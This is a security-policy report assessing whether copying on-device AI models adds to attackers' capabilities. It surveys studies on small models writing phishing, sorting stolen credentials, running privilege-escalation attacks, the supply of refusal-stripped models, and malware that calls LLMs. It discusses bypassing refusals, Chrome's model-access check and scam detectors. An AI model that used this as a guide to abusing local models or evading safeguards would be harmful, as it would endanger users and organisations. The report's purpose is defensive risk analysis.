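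These results show that some small models can produce material that looks like phishing, but not that it would fool anyone. Mishra and colleagues did not send the messages to people or explain how they judged whether an answer was usable. They cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked on links in AI-written emails about as often as in human-written ones. That experiment used large commercial models, so its results may overstate what a 4-billion-parameter model can achieve.

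There is no comparable phishing test of Gemini Nano, Phi Silica or Apple's model. E2B's score for following instructions suggests that a model of that size can write a short, plausible email. On IFBench, a harder test of the same skill, E2B scored only 38%, half the 31-billion-parameter model's score. It may therefore be unable to keep a long exchange consistent with many details about the victim. But a fraudster who sends thousands of emails can tolerate many bad ones, or pick out the good ones by hand.

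Models can also recognise phishing and still write it. When Mishra and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 7B to classify requests, its classifications matched the final labels 95% of the time, yet it answered most of the same kinds of request. A separate filter could use this ability. The researchers trained several small classifiers to screen requests before they reach the model, and the best was 98.3% accurate.

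A vendor could add such a classifier to its official interface, for instance to cover fraud in Phi Silica's filter. The 98.3% figure may be too optimistic because the researchers used other AI models to write the requests and drew the training and test requests from the same collection. Real fraudsters might word their requests differently.

### Supplying dangerous technical knowledge

Factual errors matter much more when someone wants technical instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues tested models' knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but a model that can answer them is more likely to have related dangerous knowledge.

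To keep refusals from affecting the score, the researchers took as a model's answer whichever of the four options it gave the highest probability. A model could therefore get a question right even if it would have declined to answer it in a conversation.

On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama 3 family rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Part of each score comes from luck, because random guessing would get 25%. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share it knows is:

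(0.55 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 40% for the smallest model

(0.85 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 80% for the largest model

By this estimate, the largest model contains only twice as much knowledge as one 1/400 its size. Removing the models' refusals barely changed their accuracy, so refusal training had not removed the knowledge.

Choosing the right answer from four options is much easier than writing a correct procedure from scratch. Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a proxy and warn that it may overestimate the danger if models do worse on truly dangerous questions. They know of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk.

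Their own results also show that multiple-choice questions can miss a decline in a model's written answers. When they fine-tuned models to stop refusing, the quality of written answers to ordinary trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with the greatest loss in small models, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed.

Developers' safety evaluations do not show how well these models perform harmful tasks. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without safety filters and found "minimal policy violations" at every size, meaning the models seldom produced forbidden content when testers asked for it. Google DeepMind gives no scores for what the models could supply if they stopped refusing. Microsoft has released no results for Phi Silica, but it warns that "highly technical language" may reduce the quality of the model's output.

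The developers of Apertus, an open-weight family of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, tested a model after bypassing its refusals. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the model gave partial instructions relating to indiscriminate weapons, with ingredients that would seem credible to the general public. In a similar test on tactics, it gave nothing detailed or useful, even though it had fairly detailed general military knowledge.

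Seeming credible to the general public is a low standard, because most people can't tell a correct procedure from a plausible but wrong one. The result may also not apply to small models, since the Apertus family includes a 70-billion-parameter model. The result doesn't show that the instructions would work, but it does give developers a reason to have experts examine such answers.

Small models often give plausible but false answers to harmless questions too. A Gizmodo reporter tried Gemini Nano in Chrome with his internet connection off. It correctly named the capital of Burkina Faso, then gave a detailed but wrong solution to a puzzle in an old video game. When he asked about "John F. Lincoln", a president it had invented, it produced another list that included him. It toned down its imitation of a fictional butler only slightly, after four requests.

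This was one person's informal trial, and some of the questions were obscure, but Gemini Nano's false answers sounded as confident as its correct ones. An expert might spot the errors but has less need of the model. A beginner cannot tell which answers to trust, and errors accumulate in a long procedure. If a procedure depends on ten facts and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

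A reliable document in the prompt makes the task easier because it supplies the useful knowledge, which the model would otherwise have to recall.

### Sorting stolen data

In *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) provide the most direct evidence about a built-in model, because they tested Gemini Nano in Chrome rather than an open counterpart. They considered an intruder who has access to an ordinary user's account and wants to find valuable information on the computer. The intruder could have the built-in model read the files there, without copying the model's weights or sending anything to an AI company.

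In the researchers' main test, the model had to identify which of 500 source code files contained real credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Half of them did, and the other half contained decoys such as placeholder passwords.

They measured the results in three ways. Recall is the share of files with credentials that the model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged files that really had credentials. Gemini Nano had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.65. It therefore found about 232 of the 250 files with credentials, but it also wrongly flagged about 125 of the 250 decoys. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is low if either of them is low:

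F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 = 2 × 0.65 × 0.93 ÷ (0.65 + 0.93) ≈ 0.77

A program that flagged every file would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. Gemini Nano's F1 of 0.77 is therefore only a modest improvement on not sorting the files.

The model's precision was much higher, at 0.90, when Fleshman and Lucas replaced the decoys with ordinary source files. Recall stayed the same, which gives an F1 of 0.91. They consider this test more realistic because most files on a computer do not contain decoys.

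Even so, an F1 of 0.91 overstates how well the model would do on a real computer, where very few files contain credentials. If the second test also had equal numbers of files with and without credentials, a precision of 0.90 means that the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the files without them. On a computer with 10,000 text files, 20 of which contain credentials, the model would find about 19 of the 20 but also flag about 1,000 other files. Fewer than 2% of the flagged files would contain credentials. The model would still help the intruder, who would have about 90% fewer files to search.

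The researchers also tested Gemini Nano on emails and photographs:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Identifying the type of credential in a flagged file | F1 of 0.68 |
| Detecting any personal data in an email | F1 of 0.92 |
| Detecting contact details, financial data or government identifiers | F1 of 0.74 |
| Identifying the type of personal data | F1 of 0.68 |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 98% accuracy |

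The emails came from Enron, an American energy company whose internal messages became public after it collapsed. The score of 0.92 is hard to interpret because Fleshman and Lucas do not say what share of the emails contained personal data. Most business emails mention somebody's name. If 85% of the emails contained personal data, a program that flagged every email would also score 0.92.

Another automated detector had labelled the emails, so the scores measure how well Gemini Nano agreed with that detector. If both made the same mistake, it counted as a success. The score of 0.74 is probably more useful for judging the risk, because an intruder would care more about bank details than names. But few emails contained financial data or government identifiers, so the researchers had less confidence in those results.

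The photograph test was easy because its 250 pictures came from a collection chosen for having categories that are simple to tell apart. A high score suggests that the model could sort a folder of photographs by subject, but not that it could reliably read a document shown in a photograph.

The model would be fast enough for a patient intruder. On the researchers' laptop, it took about 1.4 seconds per prompt with the graphics processor and 3.7 seconds without it. At one prompt per file, 10,000 files would take about four hours with the graphics processor or ten hours without it. The model can handle only 9,216 tokens at a time, or roughly 7,000 words including the instructions and the answer, so the software would have to split longer files across several prompts. This would take more time, and the model might miss a connection between two parts.

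Google says Gemini Nano 4 is up to four times faster on phones than the previous version and uses up to 60% less battery.

### Carrying out multi-step operations

A model can operate a computer if another program carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. The model must write each action in an exact format, called a tool call. Fleshman and Lucas tested this ability with 840 harmless requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark.

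Gemini Nano's overall score was 86%. It made the correct call 90% of the time when only one tool was available and 92% of the time when it had to choose between several. It did worst when none of the tools suited the request, correctly making no call in 75% of cases and inventing a plausible one in the rest.

Each of these requests needed only one decision. To test a longer task, the researchers staged an operation in which the model had to read text from an image, examine five files, and copy the one containing a secret key. The model succeeded in 60% of trials when given only an open-ended goal, and in 41 of 50 trials (82%) when given an explicit plan and a checklist of the completed steps.

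With the open-ended goal, the model usually carried out individual actions correctly, but did not always recognise that it had found the target. When it didn't, it repeated actions until it reached the limit of 20. With the plan, seven of the nine failures began when the model misread the text in the image. It eventually read the text correctly in all seven, but had too few actions left to finish. In the other two, it identified the right file but copied the wrong one.

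Fleshman and Lucas conclude that Gemini Nano is an unreliable planner but can reliably carry out a plan that a person gives it. The way the model failed supports the first part well. "Reliably" is generous for a model that failed almost one time in five at a task with only five files. The comparison also changed both the plan and the checklist, so it does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

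The exact success rates are also uncertain. With 50 trials, an 82% result is compatible with a true rate of about 69% to 90%. The researchers do not report how many trials they ran with the open-ended goal, so the uncertainty around the 60% result is unknown. More importantly, every trial used the same staged scenario, with an artificial image and four clearly harmless files. A real computer would have far more files and many more opportunities for the model to make mistakes.

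The researchers also used only one laptop, with 8 GB of graphics memory. The smaller variant of Gemini Nano, for less powerful computers, may do worse. The model is also limited by its short context, which a long operation can fill with the results of earlier actions. In early tests, it had trouble finding buttons in screenshots and confidently gave wrong positions for them.

Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, tested small open-weight models on a harder problem, privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a computer tries to gain full control of it. They used 12 virtual computers, each with one deliberate weakness, and gave each model three attempts per computer, with up to 40 rounds per attempt.

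| Model | Alone | With a hint | With a hint and supporting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The hint pointed to the part of the system that contained the weakness. The supporting software supplied reference material and a checklist, and prompted the model to analyse each result before acting again. Either kind of help alone helped the small models little. Qwen often looked in the right place after a hint, but then failed to take the right steps.

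These figures overstate how reliable the models are, because Probst and colleagues counted a computer as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

The researchers also identified six common ways in which small models failed. The models wrote commands that were too complicated to work, called actions that did not exist, and tried things in no sensible order. They also repeated themselves, ignored useful information they had found, and sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge even when the researchers asked for it directly. None of these failures was a refusal. Only Llama had refused, so the researchers had replaced it with a version already altered to stop it refusing.

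With a hint and supporting software, the small models solved 8 of the 12 cases. GPT-4o, a large cloud model from 2024, solved the same number with only a hint, and a human professional solved 11. Current cloud models are much better than GPT-4o. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every attempt on a similar set of 12 cases without a hint.

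Normann and colleagues also found that training can make up for much of a model's small size. They measured how often Qwen3 4B, which is about as large as the bigger Gemini Nano variant, gained full control within 20 rounds. Before this training, it succeeded in 40.8% of attempts. Training on 2,000 successful examples from a larger model raised this to 79.2%, and further training with automatic rewards raised it to 93.3%. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model without this training succeeded in 80.8% of attempts.

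These results are better supported than those of most studies of this kind, because Normann and colleagues ran each case ten times and kept the test's passwords, file locations and other details out of the training data. But the trained skill was narrow. The model succeeded in all ten attempts on each of 11 cases, but in only two of ten on the twelfth, which involved a type of weakness the researchers had deliberately left out of training.

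An intruder who uses Gemini Nano through Chrome gets a model without this specialised training. The low scores of E2B and E4B on hard command-line tasks are therefore a better guide than the 93.3% figure to what an unmodified built-in model could do alone. The specially trained model shows that a future model of the same size could be more capable.

A model running commands on a computer can also recover from mistakes, because a failed command usually returns an error and the model can try something else. In the staged operation, Gemini Nano recovered this way after misreading the image. Someone who asks it for a dangerous procedure gets no such warning if the answer is wrong.

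### Google's response and the case for controls

Fleshman and Lucas found that Chrome's check on access to the model does not keep out an intruder who already controls the user's account. They reported this to Google on November 10, 2026, and Google marked the report "Won't Fix".

The decision follows from Chrome's threat model, the developers' statement of which attacks the browser should withstand. According to Chrome's security guidance, code running as the user "can do anything you can do", so the browser does not try to protect against it. Google's reward programme for reporting security flaws excludes such cases for the same reason.

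This reasoning is sound within its limits. An intruder with access to the user's account can already open the user's files and run other programs, and a stricter check in Chrome would not change that. Browser developers would also have to put a lot of effort into defences that such an intruder could probably get around.

Fleshman and Lucas mainly object that organisations have to protect themselves with little information, because Google does not treat access to the model as a security boundary. The model runs on the device, so a company will not detect its use by monitoring the network for connections to AI services. The researchers also expect the problem to grow, because improvements that help Gemini Nano read and summarise web pages for its user would also help an intruder.

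Of the four Chrome policies tested, all of which administrators can set on an organisation's computers, only the two that govern the model itself fully prevented its use. BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled can make the model unavailable to every website. GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings can stop Chrome from downloading the model and delete any existing copy. Neither restriction is on by default.

Blocking the model also disables Chrome's legitimate AI features and any internal web applications that depend on them. Fleshman and Lucas therefore recommend that organisations decide whether they need the model, switch it off if they don't, and otherwise treat it like PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool that administrators need but intruders often abuse.

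The researchers also want Google to make it easier to see when the model is being used. They suggest that Chrome tell administrators which websites use the model and how often, and show users when it is running, as browsers already do for the camera and microphone. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, by the security company TrendAI, gives another reason for these changes: any secure website can run Chrome's model without a consent prompt, a usage indicator or a limit on the number of requests.

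An on-screen indicator would be more useful against websites than against intruders, who can wait until the user is away. Administrators could still read a report afterward, and a sudden run of thousands of prompts at night would stand out. Reporting would also disrupt legitimate users less than blocking the model, although companies would need rules to keep it from becoming another way to monitor employees.

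These controls apply only to Chrome. An organisation that removes Gemini Nano from its Copilot+ PCs still has Phi Silica on them and would have to manage it separately.

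## Whether extraction gives attackers anything new

A model's marginal misuse capability is the harm a person can do with it beyond what they could do with their best alternative. If a fraudster can write 100 convincing scam emails an hour with a copied Gemini Nano but could write 120 with a free model from a public website, the copy helps the fraudster but adds no marginal capability.

The argument that extraction adds little has three premises and a conclusion:

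1. Built-in models are no more capable than open-weight models of similar size.
2. Anyone can download those open-weight models, and other people have already weakened the refusals of many of them.
3. An attacker can usually get such a model to wherever they need it.
4. Copying a built-in model therefore adds little to what an attacker can already do.

The conclusion covers only copying. A built-in model could still be dangerous where the vendor installed it.

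### How built-in models compare with open ones

Apple's model is the hardest case for the argument because it has no open counterpart. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* compares the 2025 version with four open-weight models on MMLU (general knowledge), MMMLU (the same test in other languages) and MGSM (school mathematics problems in several languages).

| Model | MMLU | MMMLU | MGSM |
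|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2025 on-device model | 67.8% | 60.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 66.4% | 56.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 75.1% | 66.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8% | 56.7% | 74.7% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 57.8% | 50.9% | 77.8% |

Qwen-3-4B, which is slightly larger, beat Apple's model on all three tests. Apple measured its model before compression, so a copy extracted from a phone would be slightly weaker. People who run Qwen on a laptop usually compress it too, so it is fairest to call the models roughly equal for their size. Apple and the open developers have since released better models, but there seems to be no public test comparing AFM 3 Core with Gemma 4.

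A copy of Phi Silica would probably be worse than Phi-3.5-mini, the free model it derives from. Microsoft's *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (2024) gives scores on 12 tests before and after the company reduced the weights to 4 bits. All 12 fell, by 3.6 percentage points on average. The largest drop was from 57% to 48% on college computer science, but that test has only 100 questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Anyone can download Phi-3.5-mini at full precision and in a format that ordinary software can run.

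Google offers nearly the same model built into Android and as an open download. On the day it launched Gemma 4, Google invited developers to try "Android's built-in Gemma 4 model" or download the open one (*Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4*, 2026). In Google's on-device format, E2B takes up 2.58 GB and E4B 3.65 GB, so both are smaller than the Gemini Nano file in Chrome. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets people modify and redistribute them. Gemma 4 also accepts up to 128,000 tokens, about 14 times as many as Gemini Nano in Chrome. Chrome still had the third version of Gemini Nano in November, according to Fleshman and Lucas, and nobody appears to have compared that version directly with Gemma 4.

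For Edge, the comparison is exact. Microsoft publishes the weights of Aion Instruct, so an extracted copy adds nothing.

Comparing models of similar size also overstates what attackers gain from extraction. Vendors keep built-in models small so that they fit on phones and ordinary laptops. An attacker with a powerful desktop computer can instead run Gemma 4 31B, which does far better than the smaller Gemma 4 models on hard tasks.

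### The supply of models without refusals

Many people have already weakened models' refusals and published the results. The AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, mostly made by other people so that the models would run on ordinary computers. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of everything the company found.

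The supply is growing quickly. Producers published about 89 originals a month until a free tool released in late 2025 reduced the editing to a single command. They then published about 338 a month.

These figures are approximate. 10a Labs counted pages on Hugging Face, so the same weights can appear more than once. It used GPT-5 to classify the pages and did not check a sample by hand. It cites two earlier studies that used other methods and found 8,608 and about 11,000 models. Even a large error in these counts would not affect the argument, which holds as long as a few good models are available.

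A more important problem is that the label "uncensored" can be wrong. In the study of 8,608 models, such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a person might have to try several to find a compliant one. That is still easier than extracting Gemini Nano, and no one has shown that its published copies have lost their refusals.

Removing models from one website may not reduce the supply much. An account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs argues that such models survive as copies under other accounts and on other sites. Even if vendors prevented all extraction from now on, people who want a small model without refusals would still have many to choose from.

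### When an attacker cannot bring a model along

The third premise has exceptions. People can download whatever they like to their own computers, but an intruder on someone else's computer may have no internet connection, face security software that blocks unfamiliar programs, or risk attracting attention with a large download. Speed is a smaller obstacle, since Gemma 4 E2B downloads in about seven minutes at 50 megabits per second.

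*From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) studies malware that would carry a model inside it. The researchers chose seven open-weight models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, because loading a larger one might trigger alerts about the victim's memory use. The largest of the seven produced working code for two short programming tasks in almost every test when the researchers framed each task as an algorithm, added examples and allowed five attempts.

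These results require someone to do much of the thinking in advance. Hortea and colleagues still consider the models too demanding for widespread use in malware, but expect this to change as small models improve.

An intruder today may therefore be able to bring only a very small model, while the victim's browser already contains one with 4 billion parameters. A built-in model is most likely to give an attacker something new in this situation.

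### The advantages of a model that is already there

Fleshman and Lucas make the best case that built-in models change an intruder's options. The model is already on the computer and runs inside Google-signed software, which security programs are unlikely to flag. The intruder needs no account that an AI company could close. Google also updates the model for everyone, so the intruder gets improvements for free.

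Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Living Off the LLM* that defenders can use ordinary network controls, such as a list of forbidden addresses, to stop malware that depends on a remote model. If the model runs on the victim's own computer, it sends no requests to a remote service for those controls to block.

These advantages have limits. Oesch and colleagues note that intruders cannot choose which model a victim has, so they may find a weaker one than they planned for, or none. Antivirus software can also detect the intruder's program. Windows Defender flagged one version of the program that Fleshman and Lucas used to control Gemini Nano, because it could take screenshots and move the mouse, but did not flag a simpler version. The researchers suggest signs that defenders could look for, such as a script that starts Chrome, but have not tested them on real activity records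 from an organisation.

More importantly, these are reasons to use the installed copy, not to extract it. Fleshman and Lucas did not extract the model in their study. The only copying was between two Chrome user profiles on the same computer, and Chrome ran the model throughout.

| Advantage to an intruder | Installed copy | Extracted copy on another computer | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
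| Already on the victim's computer | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Runs in the vendor's signed software | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Needs no account with an AI company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sends no requests to a remote AI service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improves through automatic updates | Yes | No | No |

The only advantage an extracted copy keeps is that it needs no account and sends no remote requests, which is true of every open-weight model that runs locally. Extraction does put the copy beyond the vendor's control, since Google cannot delete it, but the same is true of a downloaded copy of Gemma.

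Open models can't fully replace an extracted model for one possible use, evading scam detection. Chrome uses Gemini Nano to help detect scam pages. A scammer with a working research copy could calculate which changes to a page would make the model misjudge it, which may be much faster than trying variations in Chrome. The open model Gemma would be an imperfect substitute because its weights are different, although an attack developed on one model sometimes works on a related one.

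Extraction itself would make this harm easier to cause. The harm remains hypothetical, because the attacker would need a working conversion, which nobody appears to have published. Google could also respond by updating the model, and Chrome does not have to rely on the model alone to detect scams.

### A person at home who wants an unrestricted chatbot

Someone who wants a private chatbot that never refuses could copy Gemini Nano from their own browser, but the copy would still refuse some requests. They would need a working research conversion of the model to change that.

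Attackers could instead download an open-weight model that someone else has already edited. Gemma 4 E2B is small enough to generate text faster than most people read, producing 48 tokens a second on the graphics processor of a recent Windows laptop, according to Google. For attackers who prefer not to run a model themselves, 10a Labs found at least one company that sells access to an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens.

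Built-in models are not especially good chatbots either. Apple says its model is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge" and recommends it for tasks such as summarising and extracting information from text.

Downloading an edited model from a stranger does carry a risk of malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned about 3.27 million model pages and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. Some of the files contained a program that gives a criminal remote control of a Windows computer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, lists the models, at least four of which had names describing them as uncensored or stripped of their refusals. Hugging Face had disabled all five pages by November 29, but another site still offered one of the files.

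Five pages out of more than three million is a tiny share, but people looking for uncensored models are evidently a target. Copying the model from one's own browser or downloading Gemma directly from Google avoids this danger, but either way the person gets a model that refuses. Downloading somebody else's extracted copy of Gemini Nano carries the same danger. For this person, extraction takes more work and gives a worse result.

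### An intruder on someone else's computer

An intruder looking for valuable files can use the installed model, bring their own, send the files to a computer they control, or search with ordinary software. Programs that look for typical patterns of passwords and keys are much smaller and faster than any language model. Fleshman and Lucas did not compare Gemini Nano with such a program, so their results show that the model can find passwords in files, but not how much it adds to existing tools.

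A language model should help an intruder most when the valuable information has no fixed pattern, as with an email that hints at a planned merger. If the intruder also cannot bring a model or send out large amounts of data, Gemini Nano may be the best tool available. In that case it adds to what the intruder could do without it, though its errors limit how much.

None of this requires copying the weights elsewhere. If the intruder wants Gemini Nano on their own computer, they can install Chrome there. Copying the 4.27 GB file from the victim would take about half an hour over a 20-megabit upload connection and create the sort of traffic that a careful intruder avoids.

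Extraction could help an intruder on a victim's computer if an administrator had blocked Chrome's interface to the model but left the weights on the disk. The intruder might then avoid a large download by running those weights in another program. However, they would have to bring that program and could no longer disguise their activity as that of Google's signed software. Administrators can prevent this with the Chrome policy that deletes the model.

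### A spam operation that wants free computation

Spammers can already get a model for free. They have to pay for the computing power to run it, which extraction does not provide. An extracted model needs as much processor time as an open one of the same size.

A website that uses its visitors' copies of Gemini Nano, on the other hand, gets free computing. TrendAI warns that Chrome sets no limit on the number of requests. The site could instead run an open-weight model in the visitor's browser, but each visitor would first have to download a few gigabytes. Avoiding that download is a real advantage of the built-in model.

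A rough calculation suggests that the advantage is worth little to a spammer. Suppose each message is 200 tokens long and a visitor's computer produces 25 tokens a second, the speed Google reports for Gemma 4 E4B on a Windows laptop's graphics processor. Each message then takes 8 seconds, so a two-minute visit produces 15. A million messages would require about 67,000 such visits from people with suitable computers.

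A million such messages contain 200 million tokens. At an assumed price of $0.50 per million tokens, a hosted model would write them for $100, or a hundredth of a cent each. The spammer can reduce that cost by reusing the same text. Finding addresses and getting messages past spam filters are likely to be much bigger problems than paying for the writing.

The visitors' computers would still use more electricity and run more slowly, and the model's refusals would remain. Limiting requests would address this misuse directly, but stronger protection of the weights would not affect it.

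### Hosted models and known malware

An attacker with an internet connection also has much stronger models to choose from. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests such models on simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results on its hardest network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

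GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Gemini Nano failed almost one time in five to complete a short staged operation with only five files, even with a written plan. Nobody has run Gemini Nano on the institute's network, but it would almost certainly fail there, given its problems with much simpler tasks.

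The institute ran the models with their cybersecurity safeguards off, on a network with no active defenders, and a setup error gave them a head start. The public gets GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards, through accounts that OpenAI can close. The test therefore does not show what an ordinary criminal can do with GPT-6.2 Astra, and many attackers could not use the tested version in place of an extracted model.

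Attackers can already download large open-weight models. In the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two such models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A long attempt at a simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

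These models are far too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop, but an attacker can rent a server to run them. The institute cautions that open models may not repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Even without such jumps, these large open models are much better suited to breaking into networks than any model that Chrome installs.

Documented malware mostly follows the same logic. Google's threat researchers have described PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, which use language models to generate code and commands while they run. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) discusses both, along with PromptLock, a ransomware research prototype whose model writes new scripts for each victim. The paper argues that all malware of this kind depends on sending stolen material to an external model. PromptLock used open-weight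 models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, which Hortea and colleagues say require server-class hardware.

A more recent example, the malware CLOSEDQUORUM, shows how attackers can limit the effect of losing an account. It consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google Gemini before choosing its next action, and can continue if one is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Capstone Technologies Group's *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant* credits the discovery to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group.

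Closing one account would therefore not stop CLOSEDQUORUM, so it matters less that a built-in model needs no account. But a built-in model would still have an advantage, because CLOSEDQUORUM has to contact outside services, and a company could block all four on computers that don't need them.

None of these programs used a built-in model, whether installed or extracted. That is some evidence that attackers prefer capable hosted models when they can reach them. It is weaker evidence that nobody has misused an installed model, because malware that sent no requests to AI companies would be harder to discover.

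### What would change the answer

Extraction would matter more if a vendor shipped a built-in model that was much more capable than open models. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced is the most plausible candidate today, because it has 20 billion parameters and no open counterpart. But to give attackers something new, it would have to outperform the best open model they could run or rent, and many attackers can use models much larger than 20 billion parameters. Any lead might also be short if open developers continue to catch up within months.

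An extracted model could give attackers something new even if it beat open models at only one skill. Normann and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that beat a 31-billion-parameter one at a particular kind of attack. Vendors want their built-in models to operate apps and websites reliably for users. If one of them became unusually good at this and open models did not, a copy would give attackers a small, fast agent they could not get elsewhere.

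Open models could also become less useful to attackers. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the training data prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly. If developers of open models adopted strict filtering while vendors of built-in models relied on refusals and separate safety filters, an extracted model might contain dangerous knowledge that open models lacked. Older open models would still be available, so the difference would matter only for knowledge that those models did not have.

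Laws that restricted the release of new open-weight models would have a similar effect over time. Built-in models would keep improving while the open models people had already downloaded fell behind, and extraction would become one of the few ways to get a current model without restrictions.

### The vendor's commercial loss

Extraction can cost a vendor money even if it gives attackers nothing new, because competitors can use the model without paying to develop it. This loss depends on the model's value to competitors, so it doesn't measure the danger to the public, which depends on what attackers could do without the model.

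Apple trained its 2025 on-device model on about 14 trillion tokens. Full training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 3 billion weights would need:

6 × 3 billion weights × 14 trillion tokens ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 operations

At the speed and price assumed earlier for fine-tuning (4 × 10^13 operations per second and $2 an hour), the job would take about 1.75 million processor hours and cost $3.5 million. This excludes staff, data, failed experiments and the larger model used to help train this one, which together may have cost far more.

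A competitor could avoid those costs legally by starting from Gemma, Qwen or Aion Instruct. Google and Microsoft therefore probably have little to lose if someone copies models so similar to ones they give away. Apple has more to lose, because it offers no free equivalent and uses its models to make its devices more attractive.

A vendor may reasonably encrypt its weights or take action against copies to protect its investment, although the legal protection of weights is unsettled. But these measures should count as protection against misuse only if the vendor can name something harmful that people could do with its model but not with an open one.
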